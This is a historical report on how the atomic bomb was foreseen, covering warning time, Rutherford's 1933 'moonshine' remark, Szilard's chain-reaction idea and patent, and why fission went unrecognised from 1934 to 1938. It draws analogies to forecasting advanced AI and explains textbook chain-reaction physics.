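# Technologies that arrived soon after they were foreseen: nuclear fission and other precedents

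## What counts as foreseeing a technology?

Some technologies that seemed impossible were working within a few years. The atomic bomb is the best-documented case. Its energy comes from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms when neutrons (particles from the core of an atom) strike them. The bomb needs a chain reaction, in which the neutrons from each fission set off more fissions. Two chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and American scientists tested a bomb in July 1945. The weapon surprised nearly everyone, but a novelist had described it thirty-one years earlier, so whether it was foreseen depends on what counts as foresight.

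Most of the dates below appear in Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), the US Department of Energy's short history of the American bomb programme. The 1933 entry comes from Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

| Date | Event | Time before the first bomb test |
|---|---|---|
| February 1932 | James Chadwick reports the neutron | 13 years 5 months |
| Autumn 1933 | Leo Szilard thinks of a neutron chain reaction | nearly 12 years |
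| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission in uranium | 6 years 7 months |
| March 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimate that a bomb is practical | 5 years 4 months |
| July 1941 | The British government's MAUD committee reaches the same conclusion | 4 years |
| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team runs the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago | 2 years 7 months |
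| 16 July 1945 | The Trinity test in New Mexico | none |

The date when someone foresaw the bomb depends on which event one counts, and there are at least five candidates. First, someone imagines the technology, as H. G. Wells did in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, where atomic weapons favour the attacker so heavily that nations have to form a world government. Second, someone identifies a mechanism, meaning a specific physical or biological process by which the technology could work. Third, someone makes a feasibility estimate, using a calculation or measurement to show that the mechanism could yield a working device at an acceptable cost. Fourth, the device works. Fifth, someone uses it, as the United States did at Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, three weeks after the first test of an atomic bomb.

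Niels Bohr's position in 1939 shows why the mechanism and the feasibility estimate need separate entries. He was then working out the theory of fission with John Wheeler at Princeton, so he understood the mechanism as well as anyone. But he thought a bomb was out of reach "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory". Ord explains that the industrial effort required was the amount of a rare form of uranium a bomb needed, multiplied by the plant needed to separate each unit of it. Nobody knew either number well, so someone who accepted all the physics could still reasonably expect no bomb.

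"The device works" is also ambiguous. The Chicago experiment of December 1942 was a reactor, which proved the chain reaction but could not have served as a weapon. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay about whether anyone will see advanced AI coming, cites Fermi's doubts of 1939 as an error made three years before the event. That is right for the reactor, but the bomb came about six years after Fermi's doubts, which makes them look more reasonable.

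### Warning time

In every case below, "warning time" means the time between the first sound identification of the mechanism and the first working device. For the atomic bomb, it was about six and a half years, from December 1938 to July 1945.

The word "sound" matters here because Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction in 1933 but no element to run it in. The physicist Edward Teller, in an interview for Web of Stories, recalled that Szilard's first candidate, the light metal beryllium, failed when he tried it. Ord adds that historians disagree about how clearly Szilard saw the idea at the time. One could also argue for a start slightly later than 1938, since a chain reaction needs each fission to release spare neutrons, and a French team didn't publish its count of them until 22 April 1939. The later start would shorten the warning by only four months.

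Choosing a different starting point changes the interval a great deal. It is thirty-one years from Wells's novel, nearly twelve from Szilard's idea, and five years and four months from the Frisch–Peierls estimate. The longest interval is the least useful for forecasting, because novelists also describe many things that never arrive, and nothing in 1914 set this one apart. The shortest is perhaps the most useful to a government, since it starts when someone could first show that the weapon was worth paying for. Intervals in this report start from the mechanism unless otherwise stated.

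Warning time also depends on how much effort a government commits, so nobody in 1939 could have predicted the interval of six and a half years from the discovery alone. Ord estimates that the American programme had about half a year with no serious government involvement, three years with a minor commitment and three with a major one, and that it spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years as in the three before. The interval would presumably have been shorter if the major commitment had come in 1939, and it might have been far longer in peacetime.

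### Whether, when and what

A forecast can address whether a technology is possible, when it will arrive, and what it will do. People often answer one of these questions and assume they have answered all three. Gosling reports that in the early 1930s Ernest Rutherford, Albert Einstein and Bohr all thought bombarding atoms was unlikely to yield practical power any time soon. They were judging both whether a particular method would work and when.

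In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Britain, set out their estimate for the British government and kept the three questions unusually distinct. They were confident that a bomb was possible, and they named the one serious uncertainty, the amount of uranium required, which they put at roughly a pound. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), a modern check of their physics, found that this figure was far too low but that the analysis behind it was fundamentally sound.

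They expected the bomb to produce an explosion equal to about 1,000 tons of dynamite, a blast covering the centre of a big city, and radioactive material that could kill people several miles downwind. They concluded that using it would probably kill large numbers of civilians. The first bomb released as much energy as 21,000 tons of TNT, according to the National WWII Museum's *'Destroyer of Worlds'*. They were right about the kind of weapon it would be, but they underestimated the size of the blast by more than a factor of ten.

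They said much less about timing. They wrote that separating the uranium would take "several months" in the most favourable circumstances, and they gave no date for a bomb. The American separation plant at Oak Ridge sent its first 200 grams to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in February 1944, almost four years later.

MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* generalizes this pattern, claiming that scientists and engineers have been far better at predicting whether a technology is feasible, and what it will be like, than when it will arrive. The memorandum fits this rule well, but the support for the rule is thin. MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, gives only two examples: Wilbur Wright's guess in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the many failed predictions of when fusion power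 would arrive. The doubts of the early 1930s are evidence against the rule, since three of the best physicists alive were then wrong about feasibility as well as the date. It seems safer to say that people judge feasibility well once they know of a mechanism, and to leave open how well they judge it before then.

### Whose foresight?

The remaining ambiguity is who did the foreseeing. Here, an insider is someone who knows the leading project's latest results, and an outsider is anyone who doesn't, however expert. Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes scientists inside the key circle, scientists outside it and the general public. He says the distinction matters because the timing of a breakthrough depends on the best knowledge anyone has, while most people, including most specialists, judge from average knowledge. An expert who finds a problem hard has learned more about his own tools than about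 what a better-informed group can do.

One reader commented that the essay's point is true but not probabilistic enough, because finding no sign of a breakthrough in the published literature is still evidence, though weak, that there has been none. That seems right, but the strength of the evidence depends on whether the leading project publishes, and during the war the Americans systematically withheld their key atomic results.

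Whether someone was an insider depended little on eminence or citizenship. In the summer of 1941 the British were ahead on the theory of the bomb, and they sent the MAUD report to Washington. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron and one of the leading experimental physicists in the United States, therefore remained an outsider until Mark Oliphant, an Australian from the British project, flew over and told him in person. The Soviet government received a summary of the report in September 1941 from John Cairncross, a spy with access to secret British files. Ord judges that the summary reached the Soviet government at about the same time as the news reached the American scientists, and perhaps slightly earlier.

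Governments need a separate category because they mostly know what a particular expert has brought to their attention. President Roosevelt heard about uranium bombs in October 1939, when Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend, came to discuss a letter from Einstein that was already two months old. The general public had no advance warning, since Truman announced the weapon on the day Hiroshima was bombed, three weeks after the first test.

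### The physics needed later

An atom has a small, dense nucleus surrounded by light, negatively charged electrons. The nucleus contains protons, which carry a positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. The number of protons determines the chemical element. Hydrogen has one and uranium has ninety-two. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and physicists call these variants isotopes. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which has 146 neutrons, and about 0.7% is uranium-235, which has 143. The two behave identically in chemical reactions, so separating them is slow and expensive.

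*Possible Existence of a Neutron* (Chadwick, 1932), a one-page letter to *Nature*, gave physicists a new kind of projectile. Until then they had bombarded nuclei with protons and other positively charged particles, which nuclei repel because they are also positively charged. By Gosling's account, even fast ones scored a direct hit only about once in a million tries. Nuclei don't repel neutrons this way because neutrons have no charge.

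In fission, a heavy nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits into two large parts. Each fission of uranium-235 releases about 200 million electronvolts, according to *Nuclear Chain Reactions*, an Atomic Archive reference page, whereas a chemical reaction such as burning releases a few electronvolts per atom. Each fission also releases new neutrons, 2.5 on average according to Rizvi's *Nuclear Physics and Astrophysics*, teaching material for students at Queen Mary University of London. These neutrons make a chain reaction possible but do not guarantee one, because many of them never cause another fission.

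Physicists express the outcome as the multiplication factor, k, the average number of fissions caused by the neutrons of one fission. After n generations, the number of fissions per generation changes by a factor of kⁿ. The reaction grows if k is above 1, holds steady if k is exactly 1, and dies out if k is below 1. A training text from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes k as a balance between the neutrons the material produces, those it absorbs and those that leak out.

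Fissions produce neutrons throughout a lump of uranium, but neutrons escape only through its surface. As the lump grows, its volume increases faster than its surface area, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. The critical mass is the smallest amount of a material that sustains a chain reaction in given conditions. Those conditions include the lump's shape and surroundings, which also affect how many neutrons escape.

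Slow neutrons cause fission in uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones. The builders of early reactors therefore mixed their uranium with a moderator, a material such as graphite whose light atoms slow neutrons through repeated collisions.

Suppose k is 2, so that each fission causes two more. One fission leads to 1,024 in the tenth generation and about a million in the twentieth. Teller remembered Szilard doing this arithmetic in Washington at the end of January 1939, when nobody yet knew whether fission released any spare neutrons. In Teller's retelling, fifty generations are enough for an explosion, but 2⁵⁰ uranium nuclei weigh less than a millionth of a gram. An explosion takes about eighty generations. The eightieth doubling gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ fissions, and adding the earlier generations brings the total to roughly a kilogram of uranium. *Explosive chain reaction*, a short explainer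 from IPFM, an international panel of experts on bomb materials, puts the time for those eighty doublings at a millionth of a second and the energy at 18,000 tons of TNT.

Nearly all of that energy comes at the end. After seventy of the eighty doublings, the reaction has released only a thousandth of it, so if the material blows itself apart a little early, there is hardly any explosion. A reaction that depends on slow neutrons takes so long that the metal flies apart before most of the energy is released. A bomb therefore needs fast neutrons, which scientists on some of the wartime projects failed to realize for years.

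If k is 0.99, a million fissions become about 366,000 after a hundred generations and 43 after a thousand. The reaction then stops, after a hundred million fissions in all, far too few to warm a cup of tea. If k is 1.01, the same million becomes 21 billion after a thousand generations and is still growing. A physicist who can measure k in an experimental pile knows how far it is from the threshold of 1, but someone who can observe only whether the pile sustains a reaction can't tell 0.90 from 0.99.

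## Who expected atomic energy before fission was discovered?

Scientists, novelists and newspapers were talking about atomic energy from about 1903, thirty-five years before anyone discovered fission. They had one good measurement of the energy that radioactive atoms give off, but no process for releasing it on demand. The measurement came from Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy, an English chemist who worked with him in Montreal. According to Kragh (2012), in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*, they estimated in 1903 that a gram of radium releases at least 15,000 calories (63 kilojoules) a year, roughly twice the total from burning a gram of coal. They called this "atomic energy", supposed that every atom held it, and suggested that it could keep the Sun shining.

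Soddy took the subject to the public. In July 1904 the Coolgardie Miner, a newspaper in the Australian goldfields, printed *Theories Regarding Radium*, an extended account of his lectures in Perth. In 1908 he gave six free popular lectures in Glasgow, which became his book *The Interpretation of Radium*. A 1909 review in The Spectator picked out the book's comparison of the chemist to an architect who learns that his ordinary bricks could, "under other circumstances", serve as an explosive far more powerful than dynamite.

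Nobody knew how to make radium release its energy faster. Heat, pressure and chemical treatment did not speed up its decay, and 63 kilojoules spread over a year is only two thousandths of a watt. Soddy himself described radioactivity as unalterable. Still, an article of early 1904, *Radium in War*, ran under a headline about blowing up arsenals from a great distance, although Pierre Curie, whose views it reported, expected radium to matter more in medicine than in warfare or commerce. For the next three decades, his forecast was more accurate than the headline.

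Some people feared that a nuclear reaction could blow up the world. Sandberg's *Don't Worry*, a short essay about a reassuring magazine article of 1940, traces this idea to the earliest years of the twentieth century. The fear follows easily from Rutherford and Soddy's supposition that every atom holds this energy, since a reaction that spread from atom to atom could then use the whole Earth as fuel. Most common elements cannot sustain such a reaction, but nobody could have shown that in 1904.

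H. G. Wells drew on Soddy's book for *The World Set Free* and dedicated the novel to it. In the novel, physicists learn to induce radioactivity in 1933, almost exactly when real physicists did, and an atomic war follows in 1956. The bombs use Carolinum, an invented element that decays like radium but much faster. It gives up half its energy every seventeen days, so the bombs keep exploding for weeks after they land. The book has no chain reaction and nothing else that would have helped a physicist decide what to try. Wells gave no grounds for the 1933 date, and he put the first use of the bomb eleven years too late.

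The novel did shape what people thought such a weapon would mean. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read it in Berlin in 1932. In *Reminiscences*, a transcript of talks he taped late in life, Szilard (1968) recalled that it impressed him greatly and that he regarded it as fiction. The playwrights Robert Nichols and Maurice Browne drew on Wells for a drama about atomic power, according to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*. Reynolds's, a popular newspaper, gave its front page to John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who had split lithium atoms with protons in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge.

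### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Rutherford responded to these hopes on 11 September 1933, in a speech to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. He began by recalling that in the same city, in 1907, Lord Kelvin had declared the atom indestructible. He then reviewed a quarter-century of work on breaking atoms up, and finally warned against expecting power from breaking them up.

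Reports of Rutherford's warning differ on how much he ruled out. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post about the remark, reproduces the version in the next day's London *Times*, in which Rutherford said that a single transformation might yield much more energy than the proton supplied, but that on average nobody could gain energy this way. He called it "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", and said that anyone who looked to it for power was talking moonshine. *Nature* shortened this to "the merest moonshine". A cable that reached New Zealand two days later, the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933), had Rutherford saying that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. The most sweeping version is in a 1939 biography, quoted by the editors of Szilard's *Reminiscences*, where Rutherford says that physicists cannot control atomic energy for any commercial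 purpose and are "not likely ever to be able to do so".

The *Times* version is about one method, and it was correct. Cockcroft and Walton's machine fired protons at a target. When a proton entered a lithium nucleus, the two broke into a pair of helium nuclei and released about 17 million electronvolts. A proton might carry half a million electronvolts, so a direct hit released more than thirty times the energy the proton brought in. But nearly all the protons missed and lost their energy to the electrons in the target. If one in a million hit, the machine used 500,000 million electronvolts for every 17 million released, a loss of about 30,000 to one. A bigger machine would not have helped, because the energy used and the energy released would have grown together. *Advent calendar #23* compares the scheme to making antimatter at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and burning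 it as fuel.

Rutherford did not account for reactions that supply their own projectiles. According to Europhysics News (2011), his remark holds for a single reaction but not for a chain reaction. In a chain reaction, the experimenter has to supply only the first particle, so the loss of 30,000 to one no longer matters.

Rutherford also left out the neutron, at least in the reports of his Leicester speech. This is odd, because he had argued in a 1920 lecture, described by Kragh, for a neutral particle that would readily enter other atoms, and James Chadwick had found the neutron in Rutherford's own laboratory only the year before the speech. But neutrons alone did not solve the energy problem. Physicists made them by bombarding light elements with charged particles, most of which missed, so producing each neutron already took a great deal of energy. Neutrons could yield a net gain of energy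 only if a reaction produced more of them than it used, and in 1933 nobody knew of one that did.

The historian John Jenkin thinks the omission was deliberate. *Advent calendar #23* quotes his view that Rutherford knew quite well that there might be ways to harness nuclear energy, especially with neutrons. Jenkin suggests that Rutherford's later public denials were a policy meant to disguise and postpone the prospect of a devastating new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* lends this some support, reporting that Rutherford feared the energy would be released before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace.

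That fear is good evidence that he took the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that he misled his audience. He could have dreaded a weapon and still thought it improbable, and he would have said the same things in public whether he was sceptical or hiding what he expected. Only private statements from the same years could show which was true, and the passages quoted from Jenkin contain none. If Jenkin is right, the speech is useless as a record of what the best-informed physicist of 1933 expected. It also backfired as an attempt at postponement, because it set Szilard thinking about the problem.

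### Szilard's idea

Szilard had no post in September 1933 and had never worked in nuclear physics. He had left Germany that spring, spent the summer helping other refugee scholars find places, and was considering a move into biology. He read Rutherford's remark in the newspapers. Thirty years later he said that experts who declared a thing impossible had always irritated him, and that he had walked through London asking himself how Rutherford might be wrong.

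By his own account, Szilard thought of the answer as he crossed Southampton Row when the traffic light changed. If an element split when it absorbed one neutron and emitted two, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a page from the US Department of Energy, credits the discovery of the neutron with prompting the idea. The two explanations fit together, since the neutron gave him a way to solve the problem that the speech had raised.

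The date of Szilard's idea is less certain than the story suggests. *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's 1986 history of the bomb, puts it on Tuesday 12 September 1933, the morning after the speech. Szilard was vaguer. On the original tape he placed himself in London in "August or September or October". When two colleagues interviewed him in February 1945, he said 1933–34, and their notes don't mention a traffic light. The earliest firm date is 12 March 1934, when he began to file patent applications. Using that date shortens the time from the idea to the first bomb test by only six months, so the uncertainty hardly matters for forecasting, and what he had in mind matters more.

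Szilard's candidate element was beryllium. According to the published atomic masses, a beryllium nucleus weighed slightly more than the two helium nuclei and one neutron into which it could break. Mass lost in a reaction is released as energy, so beryllium should have been prone to break apart, and Szilard thought a passing neutron might "tickle" it into doing so.

In the summer of 1934 he and T. A. Chalmers, a physicist at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, borrowed the hospital's radium and exposed beryllium to its gamma rays. The beryllium released neutrons, as he had hoped. But later experiments showed that gamma rays below about 1.6 million electronvolts released none, which meant that splitting beryllium absorbs energy rather than releasing it. Beryllium is stable, and the published mass of helium, which had suggested otherwise, was wrong.

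Szilard's fallback was to test all ninety-two elements one by one. He wanted £2,000 for apparatus and an assistant. Patrick Blackett, a leading experimental physicist, told him that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England, though he might in Russia. Chaim Weizmann, the chemist and Zionist leader, understood the idea and tried to raise the money. He told Szilard in 1945, after Hiroshima, that he had not been able to get it.

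### The 1934 patent

Szilard described his ideas in British patent 630,726, which he filed in stages between June 1934 and April 1935. He included a simple power plant with a heat exchanger and a turbine, but could not say what fuel it would use. He put most of his effort into finding ways a chain reaction could run, and proposed three at various times.

| Scheme | What happens | Particles handed on | Energy | Difficulty |
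|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon and beryllium | Carbon absorbs a double neutron and emits a single one; beryllium absorbs the single one and emits a double one | One for one | About 3.3 million electronvolts released per pair of reactions | Needs a particle nobody had found, and cannot grow |
| Beryllium alone | Beryllium absorbs one neutron and emits two | Two for one | About 1.7 million electronvolts consumed | Slow neutrons cannot drive it |
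| "Pure neutron chain" | A heavy element such as uranium or thorium breaks into parts | Not stated | Released | No known process |

The first scheme depends on "heavy isotopes of the neutron", bound clusters of two or four neutrons that would travel as one particle. Even with such clusters, it would have disappointed him. It would in effect move one neutron from a beryllium nucleus to a carbon nucleus, which releases about a sixtieth of the energy of a fission. Each reaction would also produce exactly one particle to continue the chain, so k could never exceed 1, and the chain would die out in a real block of material because some particles would be lost.

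The second scheme would double the neutrons at each step, and such a chain could explode. But the incoming neutron has to supply the energy for each step, and the two neutrons that emerge share whatever is left. They soon have too little energy to continue the chain.

The third, which is the striking one, appeared in an application of March 1934 but not in the final patent. Szilard wrote there of chains made of ordinary neutrons alone, possible only in a "metastable" element, meaning one heavy enough to break into parts and release energy. He gave uranium and thorium as examples because they emit alpha particles (helium nuclei), which shows that they are unstable. His condition about mass is correct, and nuclei that undergo fission do meet it. But alpha emission is a poor sign for recognizing such elements, because thorium and uranium-238, the common isotope of uranium, both emit alpha particles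 and cannot sustain a chain reaction by themselves.

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, has read the patent line by line and concludes that it describes neither a bomb nor a workable reactor. Szilard had no evidence that any element behaved as he needed. In the final text, he wrongly insisted that a chain reaction required two kinds of neutron, and he mentioned uranium only as a possible source of X-rays. Wellerstein thinks physicists who dismissed these ideas in 1934 or 1935 were being reasonable. But he credits Szilard with having done much of the thinking before fission was discovered, and with seeing at once where the discovery led.

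In the replies, a reader who had studied Szilard's papers for years disputed almost every step of this. He pointed out that the error in the mass of helium was other people's, that Rutherford himself had speculated about multiple neutrons, and that inventors draft patents broadly on purpose. He thought a patent examiner had probably struck out the uranium passage, while Wellerstein thought Szilard had removed it. He also quoted Szilard's statement that a mass thicker than a critical value would produce an explosion, and argued that this described a bomb. Wellerstein answered that this defence picks the correct parts out of many incorrect ones. He thought Szilard had named uranium for the wrong reason and had no grounds for thinking that his reactions would run fast enough to explode.

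Wellerstein is more convincing about the physics, and Szilard's own account supports him. In a later draft history of his work, Szilard wrote that he had had no conception of fission, and that without it he could think of no mechanism for the extra neutrons except heavy neutrons. He had therefore not identified a sound mechanism, so the warning time still begins with the discovery of fission.

The reader's best point is that the people who turned Szilard away had not read the patent, so its errors cannot have been their reason. The reader thinks they did not believe in atomic energy, and cites a remark attributed to Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the British government: "Do you really think that the universe was made in this way?" It was sensible to doubt that Szilard's scheme would work, but much less sensible to leave the elements untested, because the test was cheap and did not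 depend on his theory about double neutrons. Anyone who bombarded uranium with slow neutrons and looked for fast ones coming out had a fair chance of seeing them. Szilard finally did the experiment in an afternoon at Columbia University in March 1939, with a rented gram of radium and a borrowed $2,000.

He could have tried uranium himself. The reader suggests that one reason he did not was that he trusted Enrico Fermi and the Berlin chemists, who believed that neutrons turned uranium into heavier elements. Nearly everyone else believed this too, except the chemist Ida Noddack, who suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might be breaking into large pieces.

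### Warnings and withdrawal

Szilard worried about the consequences of a chain reaction well before he had found one that worked. He said he knew what it would mean because he had read Wells, and he did not want his patent published. British law let an inventor keep a patent secret only by assigning it to the government, so he assigned it to the Admiralty, which sealed it in 1936.

He also tried to warn other physicists. In June 1935 he wrote to Frederick Lindemann, who ran the Clarendon Laboratory at Oxford, about some puzzling results with indium and other elements. He put the chance that double neutrons were involved at about fifty-fifty. Until that was settled, he wanted nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries to share their results only with one another. He saw patents as a second safeguard, and hoped scientists could use them to gain some influence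 over a dangerous development without profiting from it.

Szilard's letter to Cockcroft of May 1936 shows how much his alarm depended on the heavy neutron. If it existed, he wrote, there was a remote possibility of an industrial revolution in the not too distant future. If it did not, any industry based on nuclear physics would be very limited, and physicists had no need to concern themselves with the patents. He wrote to Rutherford at the same time that he was not convinced any important application was imminent. The heavy neutron does not exist. Szilard's reasoning was sound for the routes he had listed, but those were only the ones he could think of, so it would have led him to expect very little from nuclear energy.

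His remaining leads failed one by one. In April 1938 the US Patent Office (1938) again rejected the claims in his American application. Later that year he spent two weeks at Rochester, New York, studying indium, which had more radioactive forms than it should have had. He had hoped that neutrons were splitting it, but the extra activity came from ordinary indium nuclei in a long-lived excited state. Indium was his last candidate, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to suggest that it drop the patent, because he could not make the process work. That same week, Hahn and Strassmann were writing up the experiment that revealed fission.

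Szilard heard about it in January, when he visited the physicist Eugene Wigner in Princeton. He saw at once that uranium ought to release neutrons when it splits, because heavy nuclei carry more neutrons for each proton than middle-sized ones do, which leaves the two pieces with neutrons to spare. He had been looking for this reaction since 1933, and uranium was one of the two elements he had named in the deleted passage.

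On 26 January 1939 Szilard sent the Admiralty a telegram cancelling his letter. He later remembered the telegram overtaking the letter on its way to London, which is hard to believe, since the letter had had five weeks to cross the Atlantic. On 2 February he confirmed the cancellation in writing. He also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that day, asking him to consider not publishing if uranium turned out to emit neutrons. This began a campaign for secrecy that occupied him for much of that spring.

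## Why was fission missed for four years and then explained within weeks?

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium in the spring of 1934, while Szilard was still drafting his patent, but mistook the fragments for something else. Other laboratories repeated the experiment over the next four and a half years and made the same mistake. Then two chemists in Berlin identified one of the fragments. Two physicists explained the result within days, and one of them detected the fragments directly less than three weeks later.

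Fermi realized that neutrons could enter even the heaviest nuclei, and he bombarded one element after another with them. His neutron sources were small sealed glass tubes of radon and beryllium powder, which gave off about a million neutrons a second. Fermi (1934), in *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92*, reported that 47 of the 68 elements tried so far had become radioactive. His group had chemically identified nine of the products. Each was either the original element or one that lay one or two places before it in the periodic table, as if the neutron had entered the nucleus and at most knocked out a proton or an alpha particle. The products then generally emitted electrons, which happens when a neutron in the nucleus turns into a proton, moving the atom forward one place.

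Uranium was the heaviest element known. If it captured a neutron and then emitted an electron, it would become element 93, which nobody had seen. A single capture should have produced one or two half-lives, but the irradiated uranium showed at least five, ranging from ten seconds to under a day.

The group concentrated on the activity with a half-life of 13 minutes. They dissolved the uranium in nitric acid, added a manganese salt and made the manganese settle out as a solid. Most of the 13-minute activity came down with it. They then added known samples of other heavy elements, which stayed in solution, so the active substance could not be any of them. By this and related arguments, they ruled out every known element from uranium down to lead, except polonium. They did not look below lead. Fermi suggested that the substance might be element 93, but he called part of the evidence weak and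 thought it premature to settle on any explanation.

Stopping at lead seemed reasonable because no one had seen a nucleus emit anything heavier than an alpha particle, and George Gamow's theory of 1928 explained why. A charged piece leaving a nucleus has to get through a barrier created by its electrical repulsion from the rest of the nucleus. The chance of getting through falls exponentially as the product of the two charges rises. For an alpha particle leaving uranium the product is 2 × 90, or 180, and for two equal halves it is 46 × 46, or 2,116. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, calculates that uranium is 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely to split into halves as to emit an alpha particle. That calculation assumes that the neutron acts on one piece of the nucleus and leaves the rest undisturbed, which turned out to be wrong.

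Segrè, a member of the Rome group, writes in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* that the laboratories in Rome, Berlin and Paris also wrongly expected element 93 to resemble rhenium, the element above its supposed place in the periodic table. It resembles the rare earths, a possibility Aristid von Grosse in Chicago suggested in 1934. But one of the more common products of fission is technetium, element 43, which does resemble rhenium and which nobody had yet isolated, so the test for element 93 came out positive. When Franco Baroncelli repeated the Rome procedure decades later, he found technetium.

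Historians disagree about which mistake did more harm. Sime (2015), in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, argues that physicists had no pressing reason to doubt their theory as long as the leading radiochemists were certain they had found elements beyond uranium. Pearson (2015), in a reply under the same title, doubts that correct chemistry would have changed Fermi's mind, since he had not acted on the warning already given by the surplus of half-lives. Perhaps the two mistakes did most harm together, because each seemed to confirm the other independently.

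### Ida Noddack's suggestion

In September 1934 Ida Noddack, a Berlin chemist who had co-discovered rhenium, published a critique of Fermi's claim. She mainly objected that he should have compared his substance with all the known elements before proposing a new one. She added that "it is conceivable that the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments" (translation from Physics Today's *Ida Noddack*, 2016). These would be isotopes of known elements far from uranium in the periodic table.

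Noddack's suggestion described fission four years before its discovery. If it counts as a sound identification of the mechanism, the warning time for the atomic bomb rises from six and a half years to nearly eleven. But Noddack gave no reason for a nucleus to break, and *On the Discovery of Fission*, a letter in *Inference* by the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, points out that she did not consider whether energy conservation allowed it. Her suggestion was a good criticism of Fermi, because his evidence had not ruled it out, but it gave little basis for expecting a bomb.

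Cordeiro, Ferreira and Soares (2025) conclude in *Fissão nuclear e transurânicos em nove traduções* that the groups in Rome, Paris and Berlin all knew of Noddack's paper, and that she sent the Italians a copy. Fermi's group acted on one of her criticisms by ruling out polonium, but ignored her idea that the nucleus might break up. Szilard, who had most reason to care, seems never to have heard of the paper, since it appeared in a journal that few physicists read.

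One common explanation for the neglect of Ida Noddack's idea is that she never tested it. Segrè found this astonishing, because the experiment would have been easy for her, and *A brief history of the "Delayed" discovery of nuclear fission*, a paper for the fiftieth anniversary, even claims that she did not take the idea seriously herself. *Die Entdeckung des Rheniums und die Voraussage der Kernzertrümmerung*, a note from the German Chemical Society, credits her with showing in the laboratory that many middle-weight elements precipitate with manganese under Fermi's conditions, so his test could not distinguish element 93 from them. She did not go on to irradiate uranium and look for fragments. Still, Fermi had the uranium, the neutrons and the detectors, so her failure to do the experiment hardly explains why he didn't do it.

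Ida Noddack's reputation may have mattered more. She and her husband Walter had also claimed to have found element 43, which they named masurium, but could never produce it. In a 1967 interview cited by Pearson, Segrè said this made people suspect them of rushing out claims to establish priority. But the couple received four Nobel nominations between 1932 and 1937, so chemists can hardly have dismissed them as cranks. John Wheeler, Bohr's collaborator on the theory of fission, wondered whether a man would have had a better hearing. Brazil's *Ida Noddack and the trouble with element 43* also mentions the barriers she faced as a woman, and suggests that her work for Nazi-era universities probably clouded judgements of her after the war. Politics is a poor explanation for the response to her paper in 1934, because Walter took the post of a dismissed Jewish professor only in 1935.

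Cordeiro and colleagues think the most solid explanation is that her idea made no physical sense at the time. Otto Hahn, who led the chemistry in Berlin, gave the same reason in the printed version of his Nobel lecture. That seems to describe correctly what physicists thought, but their case against her was weaker than they realized. At a conference in Brussels in October 1933, Werner Heisenberg had shown a curve of the energy of nuclei of different sizes, in which medium-sized nuclei were the most stable. Anyone who read two points off that curve could have worked out that splitting uranium should release an enormous amount of energy. The only remaining objection was the barrier to splitting, and the calculation of that barrier depended on a simplified picture of the collision.

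The division between chemistry and physics made this harder to notice. Physicists would have told a chemist who suspected that light elements were present that this was impossible, and the physicists were relying on chemists who had not looked for them. But the groups in Rome and Berlin each included both chemists and physicists, so the division was far from complete. Sime thinks later accounts draw a sharp line between the two fields partly because of what happened to the Berlin group in 1938.

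### Fragments that nobody recognized

Fermi's group came close to detecting the fragments directly. To test whether the neutrons were creating short-lived atoms that emitted alpha particles, they put uranium in front of an ionization chamber, a gas-filled detector that gives an electrical pulse when a charged particle crosses it. Uranium constantly emits alpha particles of its own, so the group covered the sample with thin aluminium foil to block these and let through only more energetic ones. Fission fragments have far more energy than alpha particles, but their much larger charge makes them lose it over a very short distance, so the foil stopped them.

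In *Edward Teller*, an extract from his memoirs, Teller claimed that if Fermi had forgotten the foil even once, fission would have been discovered years earlier. Segrè, who had worked in the laboratory, was less sure that the group would have understood the pulses. Paul Scherrer's experience in Zurich supports Segrè's doubt. Scherrer ran a similar experiment without stopping the fragments, saw the huge pulses and concluded that his detector was faulty. Segrè and Teller both told Scherrer's story at second hand, but their accounts agree on the main point.

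After 1935 the Rome group turned to other work, and most research on uranium shifted to Berlin and Paris. In Berlin, Hahn worked with the Austrian physicist Lise Meitner and the chemist Fritz Strassmann. By 1937 they had at least nine half-lives to account for, which they assigned to long chains of elements beyond uranium. To make the chains work, they had to suppose that nuclei with the same numbers of protons and neutrons existed in several long-lived states, and that these differences persisted through one decay after another, a pattern nobody had seen before.

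Pearson reports that Strassmann thought he had found barium in irradiated uranium as early as 1936, and that Meitner told him to leave such matters to the physicists and throw the results away. Barium is a product of uranium fission, so if the story is accurate, the Berlin group had the decisive evidence more than two years before they accepted it.

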